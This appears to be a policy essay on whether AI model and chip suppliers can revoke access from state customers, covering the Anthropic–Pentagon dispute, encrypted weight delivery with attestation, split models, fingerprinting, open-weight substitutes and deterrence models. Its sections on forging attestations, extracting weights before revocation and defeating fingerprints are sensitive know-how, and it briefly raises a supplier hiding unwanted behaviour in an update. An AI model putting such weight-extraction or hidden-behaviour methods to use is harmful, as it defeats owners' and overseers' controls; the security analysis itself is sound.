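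The government warned in a March filing that Anthropic could disable its model or change the model's behaviour during military operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic replies in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that once Claude is running in the Pentagon's classified systems, the company has "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence it". Anthropic also can't see how the Pentagon uses the model, so it can limit that use only by contract.

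The government soon stopped defending the claim about a shutdown. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the change through two declarations by Under Secretary Emil Michael. On 17 March he thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. On 24 March he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The department later told the court that it feared a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access to the deployed model was not its "true concern".

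On 27 August the court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to the deployed models. Anthropic had an interest in denying that it had a kill switch, but the department controlled the systems and offered no evidence of one. The finding is strong evidence that Anthropic supplied Claude Gov without a kill switch, but it doesn't rule out a supplier building a lock into a different product.

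Anthropic can influence a model only before delivering it. It can't patch a Claude model the way a software company patches a program, so it trains a complete replacement. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. A supplier could still try to hide unwanted behaviour in a new version, but a customer that suspected this could keep the old one.

A second court gave more weight to the updates. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic under a broader law. The majority answered the argument that no kill switch exists by saying that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" using deception,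 according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The majority's point applies to a military that wants the newest model. A state satisfied with its current version doesn't need the supplier again unless the supplier has set up the model to require permission to start.

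### Delivering the weights encrypted

The main proposal is to deliver the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine that can be trusted to keep the key secret from its owner. This approach relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor meant to keep data and code secret even from whoever runs the machine. Intel and AMD build such environments into their server processors, and Nvidia's recent AI chips have a matching "confidential computing" mode.

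The supplier encrypts the weights and sends the file to the recipient, who can copy it but can't read it. The recipient then starts a server in protected mode and loads a program that the supplier has written or approved. The hardware computes a fingerprint of that program and signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program and the chip it is running on. The attestation includes a random number that the supplier has just chosen, so the recipient can't reuse an old attestation.

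The recipient sends the attestation to a key server run by the supplier. The key server checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the program is on the approved list, and that the recipient is still entitled to use the model. If all three checks pass, it sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected environment can open. The program decrypts the weights inside the environment, loads them onto the AI chips over encrypted links, and starts answering questions. To revoke the model, the supplier sets the key server to refuse the recipient's next request for the key.

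Approving the program matters as much as checking the chip. If the recipient could choose the program, it could use one that obtains the key, decrypts the weights and saves them to an ordinary drive. A bug that let users read the approved program's memory would also defeat the scheme, even if the hardware worked perfectly.

| Step | What it depends on | What happens if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The server starts in protected mode | Chip maker's design, physical security | The recipient can read the weights once they are loaded |
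| The chip signs its attestation | Chip maker's signing keys, physical security | An ordinary computer can pass as a protected one |
| The key server checks the attestation | Key server, supplier's list of safe programs | The key goes to a program that leaks the weights |
| The key server releases the key | Key server | A thief can take the key, or an outage can stop honest customers |
| The model runs | Physical security, supplier's program | The recipient copies the weights out of memory |
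| The key server refuses a new key | Key server, supplier's program | A running model carries on |

A model supplier that doesn't design chips has to trust a company that does. Anyone who held the chip maker's signing keys, or any government that could compel the chip maker, could make any computer look like a protected one. The recipient also has to trust the supplier's key server. A cautious state would ask to run that server itself, but then the supplier could no longer withhold the keys.

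### When renewal stops but the model is running

Refusing a new key does not stop a model that is already running, because its decrypted weights are in memory. The program needs the key server again only when it restarts, so the recipient would avoid restarting it.

The failure figures from Meta's Llama training run give a rough idea of how long that could last. If each unexpected stop came from a fault in one eight-chip server, each server had a fault about once every 264 days. Suppose a state is running the model on 125 servers when the supplier revokes it, and every fault forces a restart. At a constant fault rate, half would still be running after six months, about 31 after a year and eight after two years. A careful operator might do better, because some of Meta's stops came from software or the network, and training strains chips more than answering questions does.

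To stop the model sooner, the supplier has to write an expiry date into the program. The program might request a renewal from the key server every day, and erase the key and the weights from memory if none came. The recipient can't remove this check without changing the program's fingerprint, which would make the key server reject it. Like a chip licence with a calendar deadline, the check needs a clock that the owner can't tamper with. With daily renewals, a revoked model would run for another 12 hours on average, but a key server that was down for more than a day would stop every customer's model.

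Even if the permission to use a key expires quickly, the key itself keeps working. The encrypted file on the recipient's drive stays the same, so a key that leaks today will still open it in ten years. As with film discs, new keys can protect only later versions.

### Attacks by someone who has the machine

Cloud customers buy confidential computing mainly to protect their data from the company that runs the servers. That company wants to keep its customers and usually has little reason to take its own machines apart. A state that intends to keep a model has a strong reason to take apart the machines that hold it, and it can do so undisturbed in its own building.

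In 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks on trusted execution environments, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All required access to the server, but the equipment was cheap. In some cases the researchers obtained keys that let them forge attestations, the statements that a key server relies on. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist attacks by people with physical access to the machine.

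That answer is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own data centres, but it excludes the threat that a supplier worried about a recipient state needs the scheme to stop. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical attacks by well-resourced actors, possibly including states, as an open challenge. A chip maker can fix a published weakness in its next product, but the servers already in a recipient's data centre may still have it.

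Attackers also need to succeed less often against encrypted weights than against licensed chips. If the chips have good physical protection, a state might have to break the lock on each of its 100,000 chips separately. With weights, the state can obtain the key by forging one attestation, then copy the unencrypted file to all its servers.

A forged attestation can work only before revocation, when the request looks like any other from a customer in good standing. Afterwards, the key server refuses even genuine attestations. A state that expected a dispute would therefore extract the weights early, keep this secret, and continue renewing its permission until the supplier cut it off.

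A supplier can make extracting the weights harder by releasing keys only to chips on a list and by inspecting the servers for tampering. It can also deliver its less capable models and keep the best one in its home country. None of these precautions would help it recover weights the state had already extracted.

### What the protection costs in speed

Performance is a much smaller obstacle than security. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with and without protection on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With well-configured software, the protected models were about 1 to 3 per cent slower at answering questions.

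| Work on Nvidia B200 chips | Speed lost to protection |
|---|---|
| Answering questions on one chip, with improved software | Under 1% |
| Answering questions on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Answering questions on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Answering questions with software as shipped, in bad cases | 30–40% |

Almost all the slowdown comes from communication, because the chips calculate as fast as before. Each instruction that the main processor sends to an AI chip passes through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, producing each piece of text took 181 instructions, and when they were sent one at a time it took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole sequence and sent it as a single instruction, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent. Traffic between chips is also encrypted, which is why eight chips lose more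 speed than four.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that may well gain from a low figure. But their paired runs differed only in the protection, and other measurements support theirs. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100, which shrank as the chips handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200.

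Starting a protected model takes longer, though probably not by enough to matter. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second on the encrypted link to a chip, so loading a one-terabyte model onto eight chips in parallel would take at least 12.5 seconds. They didn't measure how long attestation takes, and they assumed the protected environment was secure.

At the eight-chip rate, a state with 100,000 chips would lose the work of about 3,000 of them. A supplier could easily compensate for that with a lower price. The state would have more reason to object to the supplier's ability to stop the model than to this loss.

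### Split models, bound weights and fingerprints

A supplier could keep part of the model instead of sending all of it encrypted. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The supplier could deliver most of the layers and run the last few on its own servers. The recipient would then have an incomplete model, and the supplier could stop it from working at once by no longer running those last layers.

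Distance from the supplier's server limits how fast the model can answer. A model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token must pass through every layer before the next can begin. Light in a fibre takes at least 100 milliseconds to travel to a server 10,000 kilometres away and back, so the model could write at most ten tokens a second. A 500-word answer, about 670 tokens, would take over a minute. If the server were 1,000 kilometres away, the limit would rise to 100 tokens a second, which is fast enough for most users.

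The recipient could also try to rebuild the missing layers. It sees the numbers it sends out and the numbers that come back, so each token of ordinary use gives it another example. With enough examples, its engineers could train replacement layers. Keeping back more of the model makes that harder, but brings the arrangement closer to ordinary hosted access. Split hosting also needs a constant connection, so it can't be used in the disconnected clouds that intelligence agencies buy.

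A supplier that wants no connection at all could encrypt the weights with a key that exists only inside the recipient's chips, so that the model runs only on those chips. This prevents resale and copying to a third country, as long as nobody extracts the key, but the supplier can't end the use it has already permitted. It can only refuse to prepare a new copy when a chip fails, in which case the model would last only as long as the chips it came with.

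Fingerprints are the weakest of these measures, because they identify a copy without restricting it. Before delivery, the supplier trains each customer's copy to give unusual answers to a different set of secret questions. If a suspicious service later gives one customer's answers, the supplier knows the service is running that customer's copy. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put more than 24,000 such question-and-answer pairs into a model with 8 billion weights without making it worse at other tasks.

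Fingerprints are much less reliable when somebody tries to defeat them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues bypassed ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. The supplier also has to be able to send prompts to the suspected copy, which it can't do when a security service runs the model on a closed network. Fingerprints could help catch a recipient that sold its copy to a company offering a public service.

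| Method | Does it stop copies from working elsewhere? | Can the supplier end use at the original site? | Does it work offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights with key release | Yes, until someone extracts the weights or the key | Yes, if the program enforces renewal | Only between renewals |
| Part of the model kept by the supplier | Yes, until someone rebuilds that part | Yes, at once | No |
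| Weights bound to hardware | Yes, until someone extracts the key | No | Yes |
| Fingerprint | No | No | Yes |

Encrypted weights with key release best suit a recipient that wants the model in its own building and a supplier that wants to be able to withdraw it. They would probably prevent a company or a careless ministry from extracting the weights, but a supplier should assume that a capable state could extract them if it had a few years and wanted them badly enough.

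### Open-weight models as a substitute

With an open-weight model, the developer has already given everyone a readable copy of the weights, so it has no key to withhold. The developer can change the licence for future versions or sue a company that breaks the current one, but neither step stops a copy from running. Export controls don't help much either because, as SIPRI points out, they generally exempt software in the public domain.

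A state that loses a closed model can switch to an open one, so revocation deprives it only of the closed model's advantage over the open one, plus the time and money needed to switch. The state can prepare by downloading the open model and testing it on its own work.

Chinese open-weight models are good substitutes for leading American ones. American companies are adopting them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to a report that the Republican chairs of two US House committees published on 20 November 2026. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. These companies could have paid for leading American models, so a ministry that had just lost access to those models would have even more reason to accept a Chinese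 one.

The committee chairs consider the trend a security risk. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they recommend building up American open models. Congress can't withdraw the Chinese files, so both measures affect what Americans choose to run. The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude. A sudden cut-off could therefore disrupt a user's work for months, even with a good substitute available.

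China may restrict some of its companies' future AI releases. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

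The draft suggests that Beijing wants open releases to continue but also wants the power to hold some back. If it used that power on China's best models, and American developers kept theirs closed, a state that had been cut off would have to rely on older open models for longer, though it would still have every model released before the restriction.

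## Whether a threat to revoke is believed

A supplier usually hopes never to revoke anything. If a government threatens to disable a customer's chips and this keeps the customer from passing them to a third country, the government gets what it wanted and the supplier keeps the sale. The threat works only if the supplier can revoke and the recipient believes that it would. AerCap was willing to take its aircraft back from Russia but couldn't reach them. An AI company can close a ministry's account in seconds, but it may hesitate if the ministry is its largest customer in the region.

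### When a threat works

A small model shows how power and will combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The supplier carries out its threat if

*p* × *G* > *K*

where *p* is the chance that revocation works, *G* is what the supplier gains if it works, and *K* is what acting costs the supplier in revenue, retaliation and reputation. The recipient complies if

*q* × *p* × *V* > *C*

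where *q* is how likely the recipient thinks the supplier is to act, *V* is the value the recipient would lose, and *C* is the cost of complying.

Suppose *V* is 10, *C* is 4, and the recipient thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier will act, so *q* is 0.5. If revocation works nine times in ten, the recipient's expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5. This is more than 4, so the recipient complies. If revocation works only six times in ten, the expected loss is 3, and the recipient keeps the item. The table gives the expected loss for other values, and the recipient complies only where it is above 4.

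| Chance that revocation works | Supplier probably bluffing (*q* = 0.25) | Even chance (*q* = 0.5) | Supplier certain to act (*q* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |

A bluff can fail even with an excellent lock, and in the bottom row no amount of determination makes up for a poor one.

A weak lock also makes the supplier less likely to act, because *p* appears in both conditions. Suppose *G* is 8 and the recipient considers every value of *K* between 0 and 14.4 equally likely. When *p* is 0.9, the supplier acts if *K* is below 7.2, which gives the even chance used above. When *p* falls to 0.6, the supplier acts only if *K* is below 4.8, so *q* drops to one third. The recipient's expected loss is then 2 instead of 3.

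The model so far leaves out the chance that the supplier will revoke even if the recipient complies. If that chance is *r*, the recipient complies only if (*q* − *r*) × *p* × *V* exceeds *C*. With the reliable lock and *r* at 0.1, the left side is 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = 3.6, so the recipient refuses. A supplier known for cutting off customers who have done nothing wrong therefore has less influence over all its customers.

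### Why Russia kept the aircraft

Sanctions obliged the lessors to end the leases, so Russia had little reason to doubt that they would act, and *q* in the model was close to 1. The threat failed because of what the lessors demanded and how little they could enforce.

The lessors wanted all the aircraft back. If Russia complied, it would certainly lose them all, and if it refused, it would lose only those that somebody managed to seize. For the same reason, a threat to take back an item can't by itself persuade anyone to hand it over. Russia lost about 15 per cent of the leased fleet by refusing, whereas complying would have grounded much of its domestic air travel.

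Further penalties could have changed that calculation, and Russia did face some, including the ban on parts. But Western governments had imposed the ban because of the invasion and don't appear to have offered to lift it in return for the aircraft, so returning the fleet would have left Russia with fewer jets and still no parts. Russian payments later cleared the title to some of the aircraft, which removed most of the remaining risk of flying them abroad.

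A chip supplier is more likely to get what it demands if it asks for less. Demanding the return of all 100,000 chips would leave it with the same problem as the lessors. But if it only demands that the state stop renting 1,000 of them to a banned company, and can credibly threaten the other 99,000, the state would give up very little by complying compared with what it could lose by refusing. The Emirati agreement to cut AI ties with China in return for American technology involved a limited demand of this kind.

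### How a recipient can prepare

A state that expects a supplier to threaten revocation can make revocation less likely to work, reduce its own losses if it does, or increase the supplier's losses from revoking.

Protective laws are the quickest of these preparations, and Russia wrote most of its own in about a week. A state that uses foreign AI systems could forbid data-centre staff to obey a shutdown order from abroad and permit its engineers to break the supplier's locks. Such laws work where revocation depends on somebody inside the country, but they can't restore access to a model hosted in Virginia. As the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) points out, hosting computers in France may help the country negotiate with Washington but wouldn't prevent American services from being cut off.

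The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act works through government purchasing. According to Chavez, it would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance. The lowest requires only that the infrastructure be in the EU, and the highest requires control of the full supply chain, free of outside interference. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work. The reasoning is that a company subject to American law must obey American orders, so Europe should change who owns the company. But as Chavez notes, a European-owned service may still depend on American chips, models and updates.

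A state can stockpile spare chips and downloaded open models to give itself more time if access is revoked, but it can't stockpile a hosted model. The main cost is the money tied up in chips that newer ones will soon outperform.

Stockpiles are of little use without local engineers, who take much longer to acquire. The French AI and Digital Council says that, outside a few companies such as Mistral and AMI Labs, developers in France have very limited opportunities to work on leading models. The council saw the June order as a chance to recruit, since the order barred American labs' own foreign employees from the newest models.

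Second suppliers reduce *V*. A week after the June order, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that Europe had lost little, because other good models were still available. European governments also hadn't yet come to rely on American AI models as deeply in their administration as they had on American cloud services. The article predicted serious economic harm only if the restriction lasted and the gap between American models and the alternatives grew much wider.

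In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy reports that a lawyer at Baker McKenzie similarly advises companies to plan for losing a model as they plan for other interruptions. However, buying from both Anthropic and OpenAI protects a ministry only against a decision by one company, because the US government could order both to stop supplying it.

Counter-threats raise *K*. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, as AI Frontiers notes, and American labs are short of computing power. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. If American companies depended on European data centres for part of their capacity, the US government would have more to lose from a dispute.

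A counter-threat also has to be believed. If the Dutch government blocked exports of chip-making machines, it would hurt a Dutch company first, and the United States would know that. A joint threat from several countries would be more convincing, but AI Frontiers describes the existing channels for coordinating them as scant.

Preparing openly can also be risky for the recipient. Suppose a supplier would gain 8 from a successful revocation and lose 6 by attempting one. While *p*, the chance that revocation works, is 0.9, the expected gain is 7.2, more than the loss. If the recipient's engineers are likely to bring *p* down to 0.6 within a year, the expected gain will fall to 4.8, less than the loss. A supplier that expects this has a reason to revoke now. The safest preparations are therefore ones with an ordinary purpose, such as training engineers or testing a second model.

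### China's questions about the H20

Whoever controls a switch that works against an enemy can also use it against a customer. The supplier may see the switch as a precaution it will never need, but the customer has to consider who might control it in ten years.

China raised this concern with Nvidia in 2025. On 31 July the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors.

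The timing of the summons suggests the dispute wasn't only about security. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China about two weeks earlier, and Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more. A summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, but it gave Chinese buyers a reason to hesitate.

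However, the regulator could point to real calls by American lawmakers for tracking and location features on exported chips, which it mentioned in a statement quoted by TRT World. The Chip Security Act had made no progress in Congress by then, but the proposal alone was enough to support a complaint about chips already on sale.

Stronger measures followed within months. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story from November, says new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would review projects further along case by case, according to TechInformed. It also cites a Reuters finding that AI data-centre projects had received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021.

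It is hard to say how much of this came from fear of a kill switch, because Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei and other domestic chip makers, and a ban on foreign chips serves both purposes. Many Chinese buyers evidently still preferred Nvidia, and were apparently willing to accept whatever risk they saw in exchange for a better chip. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents. The review found projects worth $3.2 billion, many of which relied on Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. The buyers included local government ventures, state-owned engineering groups and universities. The total includes plans as well as finished installations, so some of those chips may never arrive.

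A lock therefore probably won't end demand for a supplier's product. The supplier is more likely to lose sales where the buyer has a good alternative or a government already looking for a reason to buy at home.

### What Europe bought after the June order

Europe's complaint in June 2026 was different, because the United States hadn't asked Europe for anything. No European hospital or ministry could have kept access to Fable by changing its behaviour. In the model, the order raised *q* because it showed that the United States would act, but it also raised *r* because customers who had broken no terms lost access too.

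American commentators made much the same point. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the order showed other countries why they should develop their own AI or find other partners. CEPA, which studies transatlantic policy, concluded that access to AI had become leverage that Washington could use "without meaningful recourse". There had been earlier warnings. The French AI and Digital Council notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services under sanctions.

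Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, responded that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". In August the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned of suppliers cutting off access "in order to coerce or punish us", according to The National (2026).

Much of the money that governments then announced was for projects they had already planned. The Commission had published its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports a target of €422 billion in total investment over a decade, with no confirmed financing. Only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

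France announced some of the most concrete purchases. Later in June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised an additional €655 million for AI. The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* says the money will help pay for computing capacity, research and an AI assistant for civil servants. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* reports that the assistant uses Mistral's models and will go to one million civil servants. The government expects installation to cost about €700,000, or less than a euro per person. Ten thousand civil servants had already tried the assistant, so the project probably predates the order.

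Also in June, France's domestic intelligence agency announced that it would replace software from the American company Palantir with a product from ChapsVision, a French firm. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that Germany's domestic intelligence agency has made a similar switch. Agencies rarely choose such systems in a few weeks, so the order is unlikely to have caused either decision.

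The largest project is a plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. The EU opened the tender on 30 July. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000, or at least 600,000 in all. The headline figure is €30 billion, of which DW says €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states. But Open Future says only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, and member states should match it. Most of the public money depends on the next EU budget. That money would be a guarantee to buy computing time, which EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) calls acting as an "anchor customer" to attract private investors.

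Investors have been slow to respond. In October the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often bid at the last moment, so the lack of bids is weak evidence that nobody wants to build the sites, but the extension suggests that bidders needed more time. The plan is also small by American standards. The National puts expected AI investment by five large American companies in 2026 at $450 billion, about 13 times the gigafactories' total.

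Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points out that the chips in these centres will still be American. Critics can reasonably say that Europe is exchanging one dependence for another. The new one would be less dangerous, though, because an American order could stop new deliveries and support but could not shut down chips already installed in Europe, unless they contained a licence lock.

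Europeans are also divided over whether to build alternatives. Some of the experts The Decoder quotes want a huge joint investment in European AI, while others think Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. EU officials have asked Washington for a channel that would restore access for trusted partners. Chavez takes this as a sign that, in the near term, they want dependable access to American AI more than independence from it.

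### Promises that both sides could believe

A supplier that wants buyers to accept an off switch has to limit its own freedom to use it. But a limit strong enough to stop an unfair cut-off may also protect a state that has broken the terms.

One possible limit is a published list of conditions for using the switch. Chavez proposes that the United States cut off an ally or trusted partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, diverting technology to banned users or stealing model weights. The partner would normally get notice and a chance to correct the problem, with a faster procedure for emergencies. The United States would try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service, and would keep essential public services running. At present, it may revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

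Published rules would make an unfair cut-off easier to recognise, and so more damaging to the supplier. They wouldn't prevent one, because a later administration can change them. President Trump, for example, revoked his predecessor's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes American chip policy as erratic, with the president relaxing some controls while Congress tries to tighten others. Chavez wants Congress to put the rules into law eventually, since a law is harder to reverse.

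The US government once gave up a similar power more completely. It stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that capability. The second step was harder to reverse, because a president can cancel a policy in a day but can't add a missing feature to a satellite in orbit. Europe had begun Galileo, its own navigation system, before the 2007 commitment and continued with it afterward. Assurances may therefore have the most effect before a buyer starts building an alternative.

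Notice also helps a recipient that intends to refuse. If a state with 100,000 chips receives 30 days' warning, it gains 3 million chip-days of use and plenty of time to copy any weights it can read. Notice is much safer for a hosted service, where the user can only collect more answers before the deadline.

Shared control of keys limits the supplier more reliably. Suppose renewing each chip's licence takes two of three signatures, from the supplier, the recipient and a third government that both accept. The supplier can't stop the chips alone, because the other two can renew the licence. The recipient can't renew it alone either, so the third government decides any dispute between them.

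If that government would back a justified revocation four times in five, the chance that revocation works falls from 0.9 to 0.72. In the earlier example, the recipient's expected loss falls from 4.5 to 3.6, which is too low to make it comply. But if the recipient had previously feared a one-in-ten chance of being cut off without cause, its incentive to comply was already only 3.6. Sharing the keys would then not reduce the supplier's influence, as long as the third government never approved an unfair cut-off. Sharing the keys would not restrain a state that had already broken the lock.

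The customer-held encryption keys that Microsoft offers in Europe keep a customer's stored data unreadable to Microsoft, and so to an American court that orders Microsoft to hand it over. They don't keep the service running.

An independent panel could review each cut-off. The United States has accepted outside checks before. Chavez recounts that after The New York Times revealed in 2006 that the Treasury was using European bank-messaging records, the programme came under European oversight. To protect a customer from abuse, a panel would have to be able to suspend an order during its review, because a dispute can end before the review does. The June order, for example, lasted only 18 days. A defiant recipient can ignore the panel, as Russia kept the aircraft regardless of what a London court decided.

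A deposit gives such a panel a penalty to enforce. The recipient places money with a neutral bank abroad and loses it if the panel finds that the recipient broke the terms and refused to comply. If *D* is the deposit, and the recipient loses it whenever the supplier acts, the recipient complies when *q* × (*p* × *V* + *D*) exceeds *C*. With the weak lock from the first example, the condition is 0.5 × (6 + *D*) > 4, so any deposit above 2 is enough. A deposit worth just over a fifth of what the recipient would lose could make up for a lock that fails four times in ten.

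The aircraft lessors' deposits were far too small to have this effect. The money AerCap collected from letters of credit in late 2022 was less than 2 per cent of its write-off. A larger deposit would worry an honest customer, who might lose it unfairly in a dispute. The supplier could ease that worry by depositing its own money with the same bank, which would pay it to the customer if the panel found a cut-off unjustified. States that fear sanctions may still refuse to leave billions in a foreign bank.

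A supplier could also deliver in small instalments, which requires neither a lock nor a panel. It could send 100,000 chips in ten batches and withhold the next batch if the state broke the terms. A state that broke them after the third batch would keep 30,000 chips and lose the other 70,000. The state is fairly well protected too, because it pays for each batch on arrival and an unfair supplier could withhold only later ones. But the threat weakens with each delivery and disappears with the last, unless the state also wants the next generation of chips.

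Even the first batch of 10,000 chips would be ten times what an intelligence service needs to run a leading model. Delivering the weights in instalments wouldn't help, because the first complete version already gives the state a working model. Instalments can limit the size of the AI industry a state builds on imported chips, but they can't take a capable model away from a state that already has it.
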